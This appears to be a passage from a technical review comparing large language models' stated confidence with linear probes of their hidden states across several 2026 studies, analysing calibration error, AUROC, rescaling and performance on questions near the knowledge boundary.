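Sahil Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026) compared verbal reports with probes, using only linear probes. Five open models of up to 32 billion parameters answered questions from nine collections, three each for factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. Each model stated its confidence before trying to answer and again afterward. Kale took the hidden state at the last token of each request for confidence, just before the model wrote its number. The probe and the report were therefore based on the same text, unlike in most other comparisons.

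Kale trained a separate probe at every eighth layer and kept the one with the lowest calibration error on validation questions. The table shows that probe's average improvement over stated confidence across the five models.

| Domain | ECE, before answering | AUROC, before answering | ECE, after answering | AUROC, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
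| Logical reasoning | −0.20 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |

The probe did better on both measures in every domain, but its gains in mathematics were small. Stated confidence there had an AUROC of 0.59 ± 0.04 before answering and 0.62 ± 0.03 afterward (95% intervals), so an advantage of 0.05 is not much larger than the uncertainty. The gap was small because the probes also did poorly in mathematics, where their AUROC after answering averaged 0.67, compared with 0.76 for factual recall.

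The gains in ECE overstate the probe's advantage. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. Suppose a model gets 80% of some collection right and reports 80% confidence throughout. If the selection cuts its success rate to 65%, it will look overconfident by 15 points, although it had no information about the selection. The probe was trained on questions selected in the same way, so it could learn the new rate. Kale also compared the probe with the models' stated confidence without rescaling it. Some of the difference in ECE is therefore a shift that anyone with a few hundred graded answers could remove, and some of that shift may come from the selection.

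The gains in AUROC are harder to dismiss, since neither rescaling nor a change in the share of right answers should remove them, but they depend on the layer. When Llama-3.1-8B was probed after answering factual questions, the probe reached 0.79 at layer 16 but only 0.66 at the last layer, about the same as the stated confidence at 0.67. This would fit a loss of information between the middle of the network and its output. The pattern is not general, however, since in Qwen3-14B the probe still reached 0.78 at layer 32 of 40, against 0.70 for the stated confidence.

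Even the best of these probes misses some of the information in the hidden state. Kale trained a second set of predictors on the states from before the answer, using the after-answer probe's probabilities as targets instead of right-or-wrong labels. On factual questions this raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731, though the hidden states were the same. A probe's score is therefore a lower bound on what a linear readout could extract, and the true gap between signal and report may be wider than the table shows.

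Kale also asked two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for their confidence, but could not probe them. On mathematics, Claude's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 (chance) before it answered and 0.79 afterward. Verbal reports of confidence in mathematics therefore need not be poor, at least once the model has a worked solution to judge.

### Forecasts: equal sorting, unequal calibration

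In Kale's data the probe did better on both calibration and sorting. Sarfati and colleagues, also in July 2026, found a case where a probe did better on calibration but about the same on sorting. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further to predict news events. Its prompt usually contains several news articles, a request for a short answer with a probability, and a statement that the Brier score will set the model's reward. On 302 questions with ten attempts each, the stated probability and the probe had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76. The ECE was 0.093 for the stated probability and 0.044 for the probe.

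Nearly all the miscalibration was in the top half of the scale. Forecasts the model rated at about 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. Relabeling 0.93 as 0.70 and 0.75 as 0.44 would correct this without changing the order of the forecasts. The shift grows with confidence, unlike the constant *a* in the two-stage model, but any steadily rising curve can be undone in the same way. Since the report sorts forecasts as well as the probe does, it probably has a shift and no noticeable readout noise.

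Two other results support this reading. Accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50% over most of the range of sampling temperatures, which control the randomness of a model's word choices. This steady gap is consistent with a shift. Sarfati and colleagues also removed single articles from the prompt, or added a misleading one, and recorded how the stated probability and a probe's reading changed. Across 1,792 such cases, the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and their changes had a rank correlation of 0.64, so they seem to depend on much of the same information. The model's written reasoning was a worse guide to these changes. In 107 of the 460 cases where removing an article moved the forecast by more than five points, the reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation.

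The probe had some advantages of its own. Its pooling method, which Sarfati and colleagues call a covariance probe, multiplies pairs of weighted sums of the hidden state and averages the products over the tokens. It is therefore not strictly linear, and it could solve the earlier example with *h*₁ and *h*₂, which no linear probe can. The researchers also appear to have chosen it from a grid of 36 layers, three pooling methods and seven reading points after scoring the whole grid on the same test questions, which would slightly inflate its score. Another type of probe in the grid, which learns how much weight to give each token, sorted forecasts well but was consistently overconfident, so probes can have consistent shifts just as verbal reports can.

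We also learn little about half-known questions from the equal AUROCs. A probe that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, scored about 0.76. All ten attempts at a question share the same prompt, so this probe gave them all the same number. Its whole score therefore came from separating easy questions from hard ones. That may have been easy, because the model got about 90% of questions right when an article contained the answer and about 30% when none did. Stated confidence probably works in a similar way. In Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model in the same family, it hardly depended on whether the model had reasoned first. The rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90 across questions.

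The stated probability also did worse on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed from the training data in subject and format. Its AUROC fell to 0.587. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a shift that preserved their order could not have caused the drop, although the internal signal may have got worse on these questions too.

### Two models without forecasting training

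Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models without special training in forecasting, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. This time they used separate validation questions to choose the probes. Both models' stated confidence was badly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255, against 0.054 and 0.102 for the probes. The probes' AUROC was also higher, by about 0.1 for each model.

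The probe's sorting advantage might be partly an artifact, because a model's reasoning often contains a draft of its answer or its probability, which a probe reading the reasoning can pick up. For GLM-4.7-Flash, Sarfati and colleagues removed attempts with a drafted answer or without a usable stated confidence. On the remaining 423 of 2,960 attempts, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so it may have had no lead. For GLM-4.5-Air, they removed attempts that mentioned a probability too early. On the remaining 1,747, the lead was 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. A shift in stated confidence therefore cannot fully explain why GLM-4.5-Air's reports did worse than the probe, while for GLM-4.7-Flash only the difference in calibration is well established.

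A rough calculation shows what a lead of this size could mean for the margin. Suppose that the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ, and that their averages are a distance *D* apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(*D* / (σ√2))

On the full test set, GLM-4.5-Air's probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.691, which correspond to *D* of about 1.11σ and 0.71σ. Relative to *D*, the reported scores are spread 1.6 times as widely as the probe's. In the worked example of the two-stage model, the report's margin was 1.4 times the signal's, so a second margin of at least that order would not be surprising here. But the calculation treats every failure to sort as noise, including any caused by a wrong target, and it describes the whole test set, not the questions near the boundary.

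### Mathematics after training for calibration

If stated confidence were wrong only by a shift, training or rescaling should make it as good as a probe. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which rewards good reasoning and well-calibrated confidence separately. They then fitted a linear probe to the hidden state just before the final answer. They also rescaled the model's stated confidence with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down.

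Training and rescaling had removed the probe's advantage in calibration. On 580 attempts at problems from two American competitions, the rescaled stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143. (The paper reports an average difference of 0.040, which does not match these figures, but its interval also favors stated confidence.) The probe was still better at sorting, with an AUROC of 0.929. The best alternative, a score based on the probabilities of the tokens in the whole response, had 0.865. Stated confidence was also among the alternatives, so its AUROC was no higher than 0.865.

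In the same experiment on Qwen3-8B without this training, the probe led by much more, 0.894 to 0.752. But that model stated no confidence, so the probe was compared with token probabilities, and the result doesn't show how much is lost when a model puts its confidence into words.

### A pre-registered comparison

A researcher who compares many probes, layers and prompts can easily report only the most striking result. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg guarded against this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (October 2026) by fixing five hypotheses and the rules for passing them in advance. They ran five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions, three testing factual recall and three testing mathematics. They report that two hypotheses failed outright, one had no support, one had partial support, and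 one could not be tested.

They compared stated confidence with a linear probe and with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Unusually, they trained the probe to detect disagreement among the answers rather than error. They grouped the ten answers to each question by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more. The probe learned to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether a question's entropy would be above the median. Disagreement and error are related, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has zero entropy.

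The three signals had similar calibration. Their ECEs were all around 0.04, and the differences were well within the uncertainty, so the hypothesis that agreement would be best calibrated and stated confidence worst failed. The signals do differ when the Brier score is split into its parts. The results below are for the 842 test questions that had all three signals, after rescaling.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier |
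|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Linear probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE and the lowest resolution. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so a perfect signal would have a resolution of 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.20. Stated confidence reached about 16% of that, the probe 25% and agreement 31%. Stated confidence got its low ECE by staying close to the average success rate, as the constant forecast of 0.6 did in the earlier example. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set used here, its rescaled value never went above 0.5.

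The signals had already been rescaled, so a shift cannot explain this gap in resolution. The choice of questions favored the probe, because the 842 come only from combinations in which a probe had first beaten several baselines on other questions. But the probe was trained to predict disagreement, and one trained on right and wrong answers might have done better.

The other failed hypothesis was that stated confidence would be stable across different ways of asking. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing. They had required rank correlations of at least 0.6 between formats, but found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

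Readout noise would have to be very large to explain these figures on its own. In the worked example, where questions have a standard deviation of 2 around the boundary, two reports of the same signal with independent readout noise would have a correlation of 0.83. Lowering that to 0.25 would take nearly four times as much readout noise, which would raise the margin for the report from 2.33 to about 6.6. But the formats also differ in other ways. Of the 15,000 numerical reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and this clustering limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure. The choice to pass also depends on the model's threshold.

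Even so, the models' stated confidences cannot all be taken at face value. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and passing earned nothing, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A model that was 90% confident would expect to gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points by answering. Yet on questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more, the models passed 26.8% of the time.

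The partly supported hypothesis was about where in the network the probe starts to work. On average, the probe first became informative about 7% of the way through the layers on recall questions and about 28% on mathematics. This difference was only marginal in the planned test at five depths. It was clearer in a finer test at 21 depths, which Ghosh and colleagues designed after seeing the first results and labeled as a follow-up. Most of the difference came from one set of school arithmetic problems. The signal did not appear reliably earlier in larger models.

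A simple baseline weakens the case that these early probes detect anything about knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier only on the words in each question, giving rare words more weight. At the depth where the probe first became informative, this bag-of-words classifier did at least as well as the probe in 12 of the 24 combinations that passed their checks, including nine of the 11 for factual recall. For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on hard trivia, the probe's AUROC at that depth was 0.729, compared with 0.802 for the bag of words. The probe reached 0.853 at its best layer. It also beat the baseline at some layer in all 24 combinations, but the checks required this, so it is not independent evidence. A probe's accuracy may partly reflect the kind of question, which is a reason to use controls.

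Ghosh and colleagues' remaining two hypotheses added little. They expected certain kinds of question to produce characteristic disagreements between stated confidence and the other signals, but the pattern did not repeat across models and question sets. They also planned to compare the 7-billion-parameter model before and after instruction tuning, but the untuned version used essentially only two of the five confidence labels, too few for the test.

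### When rescaling removes most of the gap

Probes do not always perform clearly better. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to decide whether a person or a model should have the final say on a question, which required knowing how far to trust the model's answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, they compared two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, with several signals taken from the model's output, including its stated confidence. Both probes read the hidden state at the end of a completed answer.

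Before rescaling, the ECE was 0.141 for the linear probe, 0.125 for the neural network and 0.221 for stated confidence. Shi and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which passes each score through a logistic curve fitted to graded answers. Stated confidence went from the highest ECE to the lowest, at 0.020, compared with 0.039 for the neural network and 0.072 for the linear probe. Most of its original calibration error came from a systematic shift in the scores, which rescaling corrected.

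After rescaling, the Brier scores were 0.184 for the linear probe, 0.196 for the neural network and 0.198 for stated confidence. The linear probe's lead of 0.014 over stated confidence is somewhat smaller than the 0.019 in Ghosh and colleagues' data, and the neural network's lead of 0.002 is negligible. So whether this model has a sorting gap depends on which probe one uses.

Shi and colleagues also warn that pooling can make a rescaled signal look better than it is. Rescaling signals from the outputs of closed models on pooled data lowered the overall ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within single question sets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Overconfidence on one set can cancel underconfidence on another. They found a similar problem with pooled AUROC, which is higher when a signal tracks which set a question comes from.

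In another test on Qwen3.5-9B, they estimated how well it was possible to predict whether the model's answers were right. They sampled five answers to each question and used the model's success on four of them to predict whether the fifth was right. Averaged within question sets, this had an AUROC of 0.86. Agreement among the answers, which needs no answer key, had 0.70, and an add-on they had trained to judge the model's answers had 0.73. Both were far below the 0.86 achieved with even a crude estimate of the pass rate, so a trained readout is not a perfect measure of what a model knows either.

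The table groups these comparisons by what differed between the probe and stated confidence. Stated confidence had an ECE as low as the probe's or lower in every comparison where researchers had rescaled it, and a higher ECE than the probe's wherever they had not. Sorting showed no such pattern, and the gap between the probe and stated confidence ranged from none to large.

| What differed | Study and setting | Calibration (ECE), probe against stated | Sorting, probe against stated |
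|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | Sarfati and colleagues, Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 against 0.093 | AUROC about 0.76 for both |
| Calibration, with sorting uncertain | Sarfati and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 against 0.287 | AUROC higher by 0.055 (−0.006 to 0.111) |
| Both | Sarfati and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 against 0.255 | AUROC higher by 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) |
| Both | *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, recall and logic after answering | Lower by 0.17 and 0.18 | AUROC higher by 0.10 and 0.15 |
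| Both, by a little | *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, mathematics after answering | Lower by 0.06 | AUROC higher by 0.07 |
| Sorting only | Ghosh and colleagues, 842 questions, rescaled | 0.034 against 0.033 | Resolution 0.052 against 0.032 |
| Sorting, with stated confidence better calibrated | Sarfati and colleagues, mathematics after DCPO, rescaled | 0.143 against 0.125 | AUROC 0.929 against at most 0.865 |
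| Sorting by a little, with stated confidence better calibrated | Shi and colleagues, linear probe, rescaled | 0.072 against 0.020 | Brier 0.184 against 0.198 |
| Sorting, with calibration not compared | Mahaut and colleagues, true and false statements | – | Precision-recall area higher by at least 0.1 in seven of eight models |

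## Comparisons on questions near the boundary

Most questions in an ordinary test set lie far from the boundary, and one answer per question cannot show which ones lie close to it. Xi and colleagues collected ten answers to every question, as Sarfati and colleagues did for their forecasts. But Xi and colleagues also compared the probe with stated confidence at different levels of success, and among several answers to the same question. Of the studies covered here, theirs comes closest to measuring the second margin.

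### Ten answers to every question

Xi and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, both trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The test questions came from TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open, and SimpleQA-Verified. TriviaQA was also the source of the probe's training questions. EntityQuestions turns facts from the Wikidata database into questions, and SimpleQA-Verified is so hard that Qwen answered only 6.6% of its questions correctly. The table gives Qwen's results on 1,000 questions from each collection.

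| Collection | Share of answers right | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 |

The probe did better on both measures in all four collections. Ministral's stated confidence was less well calibrated than Qwen's, with ECEs from 0.247 to 0.761, and the probe's lead in AUROC ranged from about 0.10 on SimpleQA-Verified to 0.25 on TriviaQA.

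Missing confidence scores could have distorted this comparison. On NQ-open, Qwen gave no usable number for 28% of its answers, while the probe scored all of them. If Qwen tends to leave out its confidence on particular kinds of question, the two methods were tested on different mixes of questions. Xi and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on 690 NQ-open questions for which every method they compared had scored at least half the answers. On these, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.716 and the probe 0.834, so the gap hardly changed.

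### What rescaling removes

Recalibrating Qwen's stated confidence removes most of its calibration error on TriviaQA. Xi and colleagues fitted an isotonic curve to stated confidence on other TriviaQA questions and applied it to the test questions. Qwen's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015, but its AUROC stayed at 0.825, against 0.948 for the probe. Ministral's ECE fell from 0.247 to 0.020, but its AUROC stayed at 0.669, against 0.919 for the probe.

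The remaining gap between stated confidence and the probe is large. The normal-distribution formula applied earlier to GLM-4.5-Air gives Qwen's stated confidence a spread 1.7 times that of the probe's readings, with each spread measured relative to the distance between its averages for right and wrong answers. For Ministral the ratio is 3.2. The gap also appears in the Brier score. Before rescaling, Qwen's stated confidence reached 30% of the highest possible resolution on TriviaQA, and the probe reached 59%. For Ministral the shares were 8% and 51%.

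The full response contains a little information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. Xi and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen's stated confidence, the length of its reasoning, the number of hesitations and its token probabilities. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.858 on TriviaQA, which closes about a quarter of the gap.

The same isotonic curve failed on the other three collections, leaving Qwen's stated confidence with an ECE of 0.267 on EntityQuestions, 0.245 on NQ-open and 0.310 on SimpleQA-Verified. The probe also came from TriviaQA, but its ECE stayed below 0.08 on all three. Part of the curve's failure follows directly from the weaker sorting of stated confidence, so these results don't establish that stated confidence has a different, unpredictable shift on every collection.

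The less a confidence reading separates right from wrong answers, the more its meaning depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model states a confidence of 85 for 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If 73% of all its answers are right, as on TriviaQA, then answers with an 85 are right 57% of the time, and a calibration curve fitted on TriviaQA will convert 85 to 0.57. If only 27% of its answers are right, as on EntityQuestions, answers with an 85 are right 16% of the time, so the same curve is off by 41 points. Now suppose another reading occurs for 30% of right answers but only 2% of wrong ones. Answers with this reading are right 98% of the time on TriviaQA and 85% on EntityQuestions, so a curve fitted on TriviaQA is off by only 13 points on EntityQuestions.

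Fitting a new curve for each collection would therefore probably restore the calibration of stated confidence, so the failed transfer adds little evidence for readout noise beyond the AUROC. The failure still matters in practice because someone who asks a model an unfamiliar kind of question usually has no graded answers for fitting a new curve.

### Where the probe and stated confidence diverge

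Xi and colleagues also sorted the 1,000 TriviaQA questions by Qwen's average stated confidence and divided them into ten groups of 100. The table gives averages for each group.

| Group | Stated confidence | Probe | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.191 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.803 | 0.337 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 0.866 | 0.461 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 0.907 | 0.601 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.938 | 0.836 | 0.891 |
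| 6 | 0.952 | 0.900 | 0.916 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 0.935 | 0.940 |
| 8 | 0.966 | 0.953 | 0.977 |
| 9 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.989 |

In the top six groups, the probe and Qwen's stated confidence are both within six points of the share of right answers. They diverge in the fourth group, where Qwen states 0.907, the probe gives 0.601, and the share of right answers is 0.546. Below that, only the probe stays close to the actual results. Stated confidence is furthest off in the lowest group, well away from a boundary at 0.5, which fits a shift better than noise.

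Taken at face value, these numbers would not show which side of the boundary a question is on. Even the lowest group has an average stated confidence of 0.675, so a reader who used 0.5 as the cutoff would conclude that the model knows the answer to the typical question in every group, including the questions it gets right one time in seven. But the share of right answers rises from each group to the next, so a reader who knew this table could correct the averages. By interpolation between the groups, a pass rate of 0.5 corresponds to a stated confidence of about 0.89 and a pass rate of 0.8 to about 0.93, so the reader would have to detect a difference of about 0.04. Over the same range, the probe's output rises from about 0.55 to 0.77.

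This is the small slope *b* of the two-stage model. How much harm it does depends on the noise in the reports, which the table doesn't show because it averages over 100 questions. Averaging also makes the probe look more accurate than it is. Xi and colleagues formed the groups by stated confidence, so a group in which the probe is far too high on some questions and far too low on others would still have an accurate average. An average success of 0.546 also doesn't show that the questions in the fourth group are near the boundary, because the group could be a mixture of questions that Qwen always gets right and others that it always gets wrong.

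Xi and colleagues also ordered the same questions by how far stated confidence exceeded the probe reading and divided them into quarters. On average, the two readings differed by 0.03 or less in two of the quarters and by 0.575 in the quarter with the largest excess. An earlier paper, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Kevin Liu and colleagues, 2023), compared probes with the probabilities that models gave when queried directly about a statement. In many of its cases, the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers rather than from a larger number of confident, correct ones.

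The best evidence on half-known questions comes from a multiple-choice test, because there Xi and colleagues picked out such questions without using either reading. They gave Qwen 1,502 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with the options in four different orders, so that the right option stood once in each position. They ran each order five times. If Qwen's most common answer changed with the order, it presumably had no firm answer. It got 42% of its answers to these questions right. Its stated confidence on them averaged 0.848, and a probe retrained on MMLU gave 0.573. Where Qwen gave the same right answer in every order, the averages were 0.938 and 0.909. (Both readings also stayed high where Qwen gave the same wrong answer in every order.)

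This test allows a rough estimate of how much the small slope of stated confidence widens its margin of error. Qwen's success falls by 0.567 between the questions with a firm right answer and those without one, while its stated confidence falls by 0.090 and the probe's reading by 0.336. When Xi and colleagues repeated the same prompt, the standard deviation was 0.042 for stated confidence and 0.084 for the probe's reading. Stated confidence is therefore steadier, but dividing each standard deviation by its slope, as in the two-stage model, gives it the larger error on the scale of the pass rate, 0.26 compared with 0.14 for the probe.

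The estimate covers only variation between repeated runs, so it leaves out errors that occur in every run, such as a probe's scores always being too high on a certain kind of question.

### How well each reading estimates the pass rate

Recurring errors account for most of the probe's error. Xi and colleagues had each model answer TriviaQA training questions 20 times and split the answers to each question in half. They estimated the pass rate from one half, checked the estimate against the other, and subtracted the error caused by the second half's small size. They report the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss.

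For Qwen, one probe reading missed the pass rate by 0.229. Grading one attempt, and guessing a pass rate of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, missed by 0.239. A single probe reading is therefore about as informative about the pass rate as a single graded attempt. With ten attempts, the share of right answers missed by only 0.077, while the average of ten probe readings still missed by 0.187. If the probe's errors had been independent across attempts, averaging would have reduced the miss to about 0.07.

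Part of this lasting error arises because the average probe readings are too close to the middle of the scale. Qwen got at least 95% of its attempts right on 57.5% of the questions, but the average probe reading reached 0.95 on only 41.6%. For Ministral the shares were 51.5% and 21.7%. Stretching the scale could correct this part of the error, but the rest would remain, since the average probe reading correlated with the share of right answers at only 0.87 for Qwen and 0.85 for Ministral.

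We can convert these errors into margins by assuming they are normally distributed and equally large at every pass rate. The margin for one probe reading on Qwen is then 1.645 × 0.229 ≈ 0.38. With the boundary at 0.5, a single reading would reliably identify a known question only if the question's pass rate were above 0.88. The margin is 0.31 for the average of ten readings and 0.13 for ten graded attempts.

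The second assumption is certainly wrong for the graded attempts. At a pass rate of 0.5, the share of right answers in ten attempts has a standard deviation of 0.16, about twice the average error of 0.077. The average is lower because it includes many questions on which Qwen almost always gets the same result. The margin for ten attempts near the boundary is therefore about 0.26. The probe's error may also be larger near the boundary than on average.

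Xi and colleagues did not calculate this error for stated confidence, but their Brier scores give a rough idea of it. Suppose a reading gives the same confidence *c* to every attempt at a question whose pass rate is *q*. Its Brier score on that question is then

(*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the same for every reading of the same question, so if one reading has a higher Brier score than another, the difference is the extra squared error in its estimate of the pass rate. On TriviaQA, Qwen's rescaled stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.128 and the probe 0.081, a difference of 0.047. Adding this to the square of the probe's error gives

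√(0.229² + 0.047) ≈ 0.32

for stated confidence. The same calculation for Ministral gives 0.37, against 0.24 for the probe.

As an estimate of pass rate, stated confidence has about 1.4 times the probe's error for Qwen and about 1.6 times for Ministral. Under the assumptions used for the probe, the margin of error for Qwen's stated confidence would be 0.52, compared with 0.38 for the probe. A margin of 0.52 is more than the distance from 0.5 to 1, so a single stated confidence could not reliably show which side of 0.5 a question falls on, however well Qwen knew the answer. This conclusion is too pessimistic for questions far from the boundary, where errors are likely to be smaller.

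The ratio is more trustworthy than the margins, but it has weaknesses. The probe's error comes from training questions with very random word choices, while the Brier scores come from test questions with less random ones. The probe's reading also varies between attempts at the same question and tends to be higher on correct attempts. This lowers its Brier score without improving its estimate of the pass rate, so the true ratio is probably somewhat smaller.

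### Ranking answers to the same question

Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to 1,019 of the 4,000 questions, and Ministral to 1,012. On these questions, Xi and colleagues separately measured how well the probe, stated confidence, and answer frequency pick out the right attempts, using within-question AUROC. Answer frequency is how often the same answer appears among the model's ten answers to a question.

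| Collection | Qwen: probe | Qwen: frequency | Qwen: stated | Ministral: probe | Ministral: frequency | Ministral: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.585 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.568 |
| NQ-open | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.521 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.487 |
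| All four | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 |

The probe outperforms stated confidence on questions near the boundary, but both do far worse on them than over whole test sets. Counting how often an answer recurs works about as well as the probe and requires no access to hidden states. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, Qwen's stated confidence scored slightly higher than the probe, but the probe's 95% interval runs from 0.511 to 0.610, so the two cannot be told apart. They also cannot be told apart on NQ-open, where stated confidence falls just inside the probe's interval.

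The probe is also of little use for choosing an answer. Xi and colleagues had Qwen answer each TriviaQA question 32 times and kept the answer with the highest probe reading. That answer was right for 77.8% of the questions, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer, although 87.9% of the questions had at least one right answer among the 32. On NQ-open, the most common answer was right more often than the one with the highest probe reading, 49.2% to 45.8%.

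The within-question results concern whether a particular answer is right, while the second margin concerns the pass rate. Even a perfect reading of the pass rate cannot rank the answers to one question, because it gives them all the same score, like the constant forecast of 0.6 in the earlier example. These results therefore do not show that the probe misplaces questions near the boundary.

The 2025 paper *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, which repeated Azaria and Mitchell's work, had two older models, Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, answer each trivia question ten times, and kept only questions answered correctly about half the time. It then trained Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and tested it on questions from a quiz website that it had not seen in training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 59.4% for Llama 2 and 58.3% for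 OPT, where guessing would give about 50%. On Azaria and Mitchell's original true and false statements, the same kind of network had reached 83% for Llama 2.

The paper concludes that such probes are inadequate for judging a model's own answers. But every question in the test had nearly the same pass rate, so knowing the pass rate could not help, and the network could use only differences between answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the network's accuracy of 59.4% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, close to the 0.637 and 0.650 that Xi and colleagues found with linear probes on much newer models.

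### Evidence for a larger internal advantage

Other researchers have found that hidden states are much better than a model's outputs at ranking answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a model's hidden states may identify the right answer while the model keeps giving a wrong one. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, paired every right answer to a question with every wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. This is nearly the same as a within-question AUROC.

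Gekhman and colleagues had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. They compared a linear probe with three scores calculated from token probabilities, including P(True). The probe ranked answers better than any of these scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage over the best of them was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

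Gekhman and colleagues tried asking models to state their confidence on several numerical scales, but dropped this because early results were poor and P(True) did much better. The 40% therefore does not compare the probe with stated confidence, and the gap between those two was probably even larger on their questions.

One of their examples shows that ranking answers correctly is different from determining whether the model knows the answer. They asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The model nearly always answered BMW. The probe earned a perfect score by ranking both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. But it gave the correct answers probabilities of only 0.465 and 0.080, so someone using a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected both and concluded that the model did not know the answer.

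### Why the results on ranking differ

Differences in how the probes were trained may explain part of the conflict. Xi and colleagues trained theirs on about one answer per question. Right answers then come mostly from questions the model knows and wrong answers from questions it does not, so a probe can do well by learning to recognize known questions. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by using only questions that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most probable token. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one to the same question, which they got by making the model's word choices more random, so their probe could not succeed just by recognizing known questions. They did not test whether ordinary training would have given a weaker result.

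Training cannot be the whole explanation, because *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* also trained its probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions and still found only a weak signal. It used only questions that the models got right about half the time, whereas Gekhman and colleagues trained on questions the model probably knew the answers to. When a model is guessing between two names, its hidden states may contain nothing that distinguishes the right one, however the probe is trained. The paper's older models and nonlinear probe may also have contributed to the weak result.

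The two studies also read the hidden state at different points. Gekhman and colleagues read it after the model had processed a complete answer, and Xi and colleagues read it just before the answer began. Orgad and colleagues found that the position can matter a lot. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. But Xi and colleagues tried seven positions, including the last token of the answer, and found that the one they chose was close to the best in every setting. Their models reason before they answer, so the hidden state just before the answer may already reflect which answer is coming.

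The choice of answers to rank probably matters most. Gekhman and colleagues counted each distinct answer once, so an answer the model gave once in 1,000 attempts had the same weight as one it gave 700 times. They also included correct answers that the model never gave. Xi and colleagues counted an answer each time it appeared among the ten, and did not count answers the model never gave.

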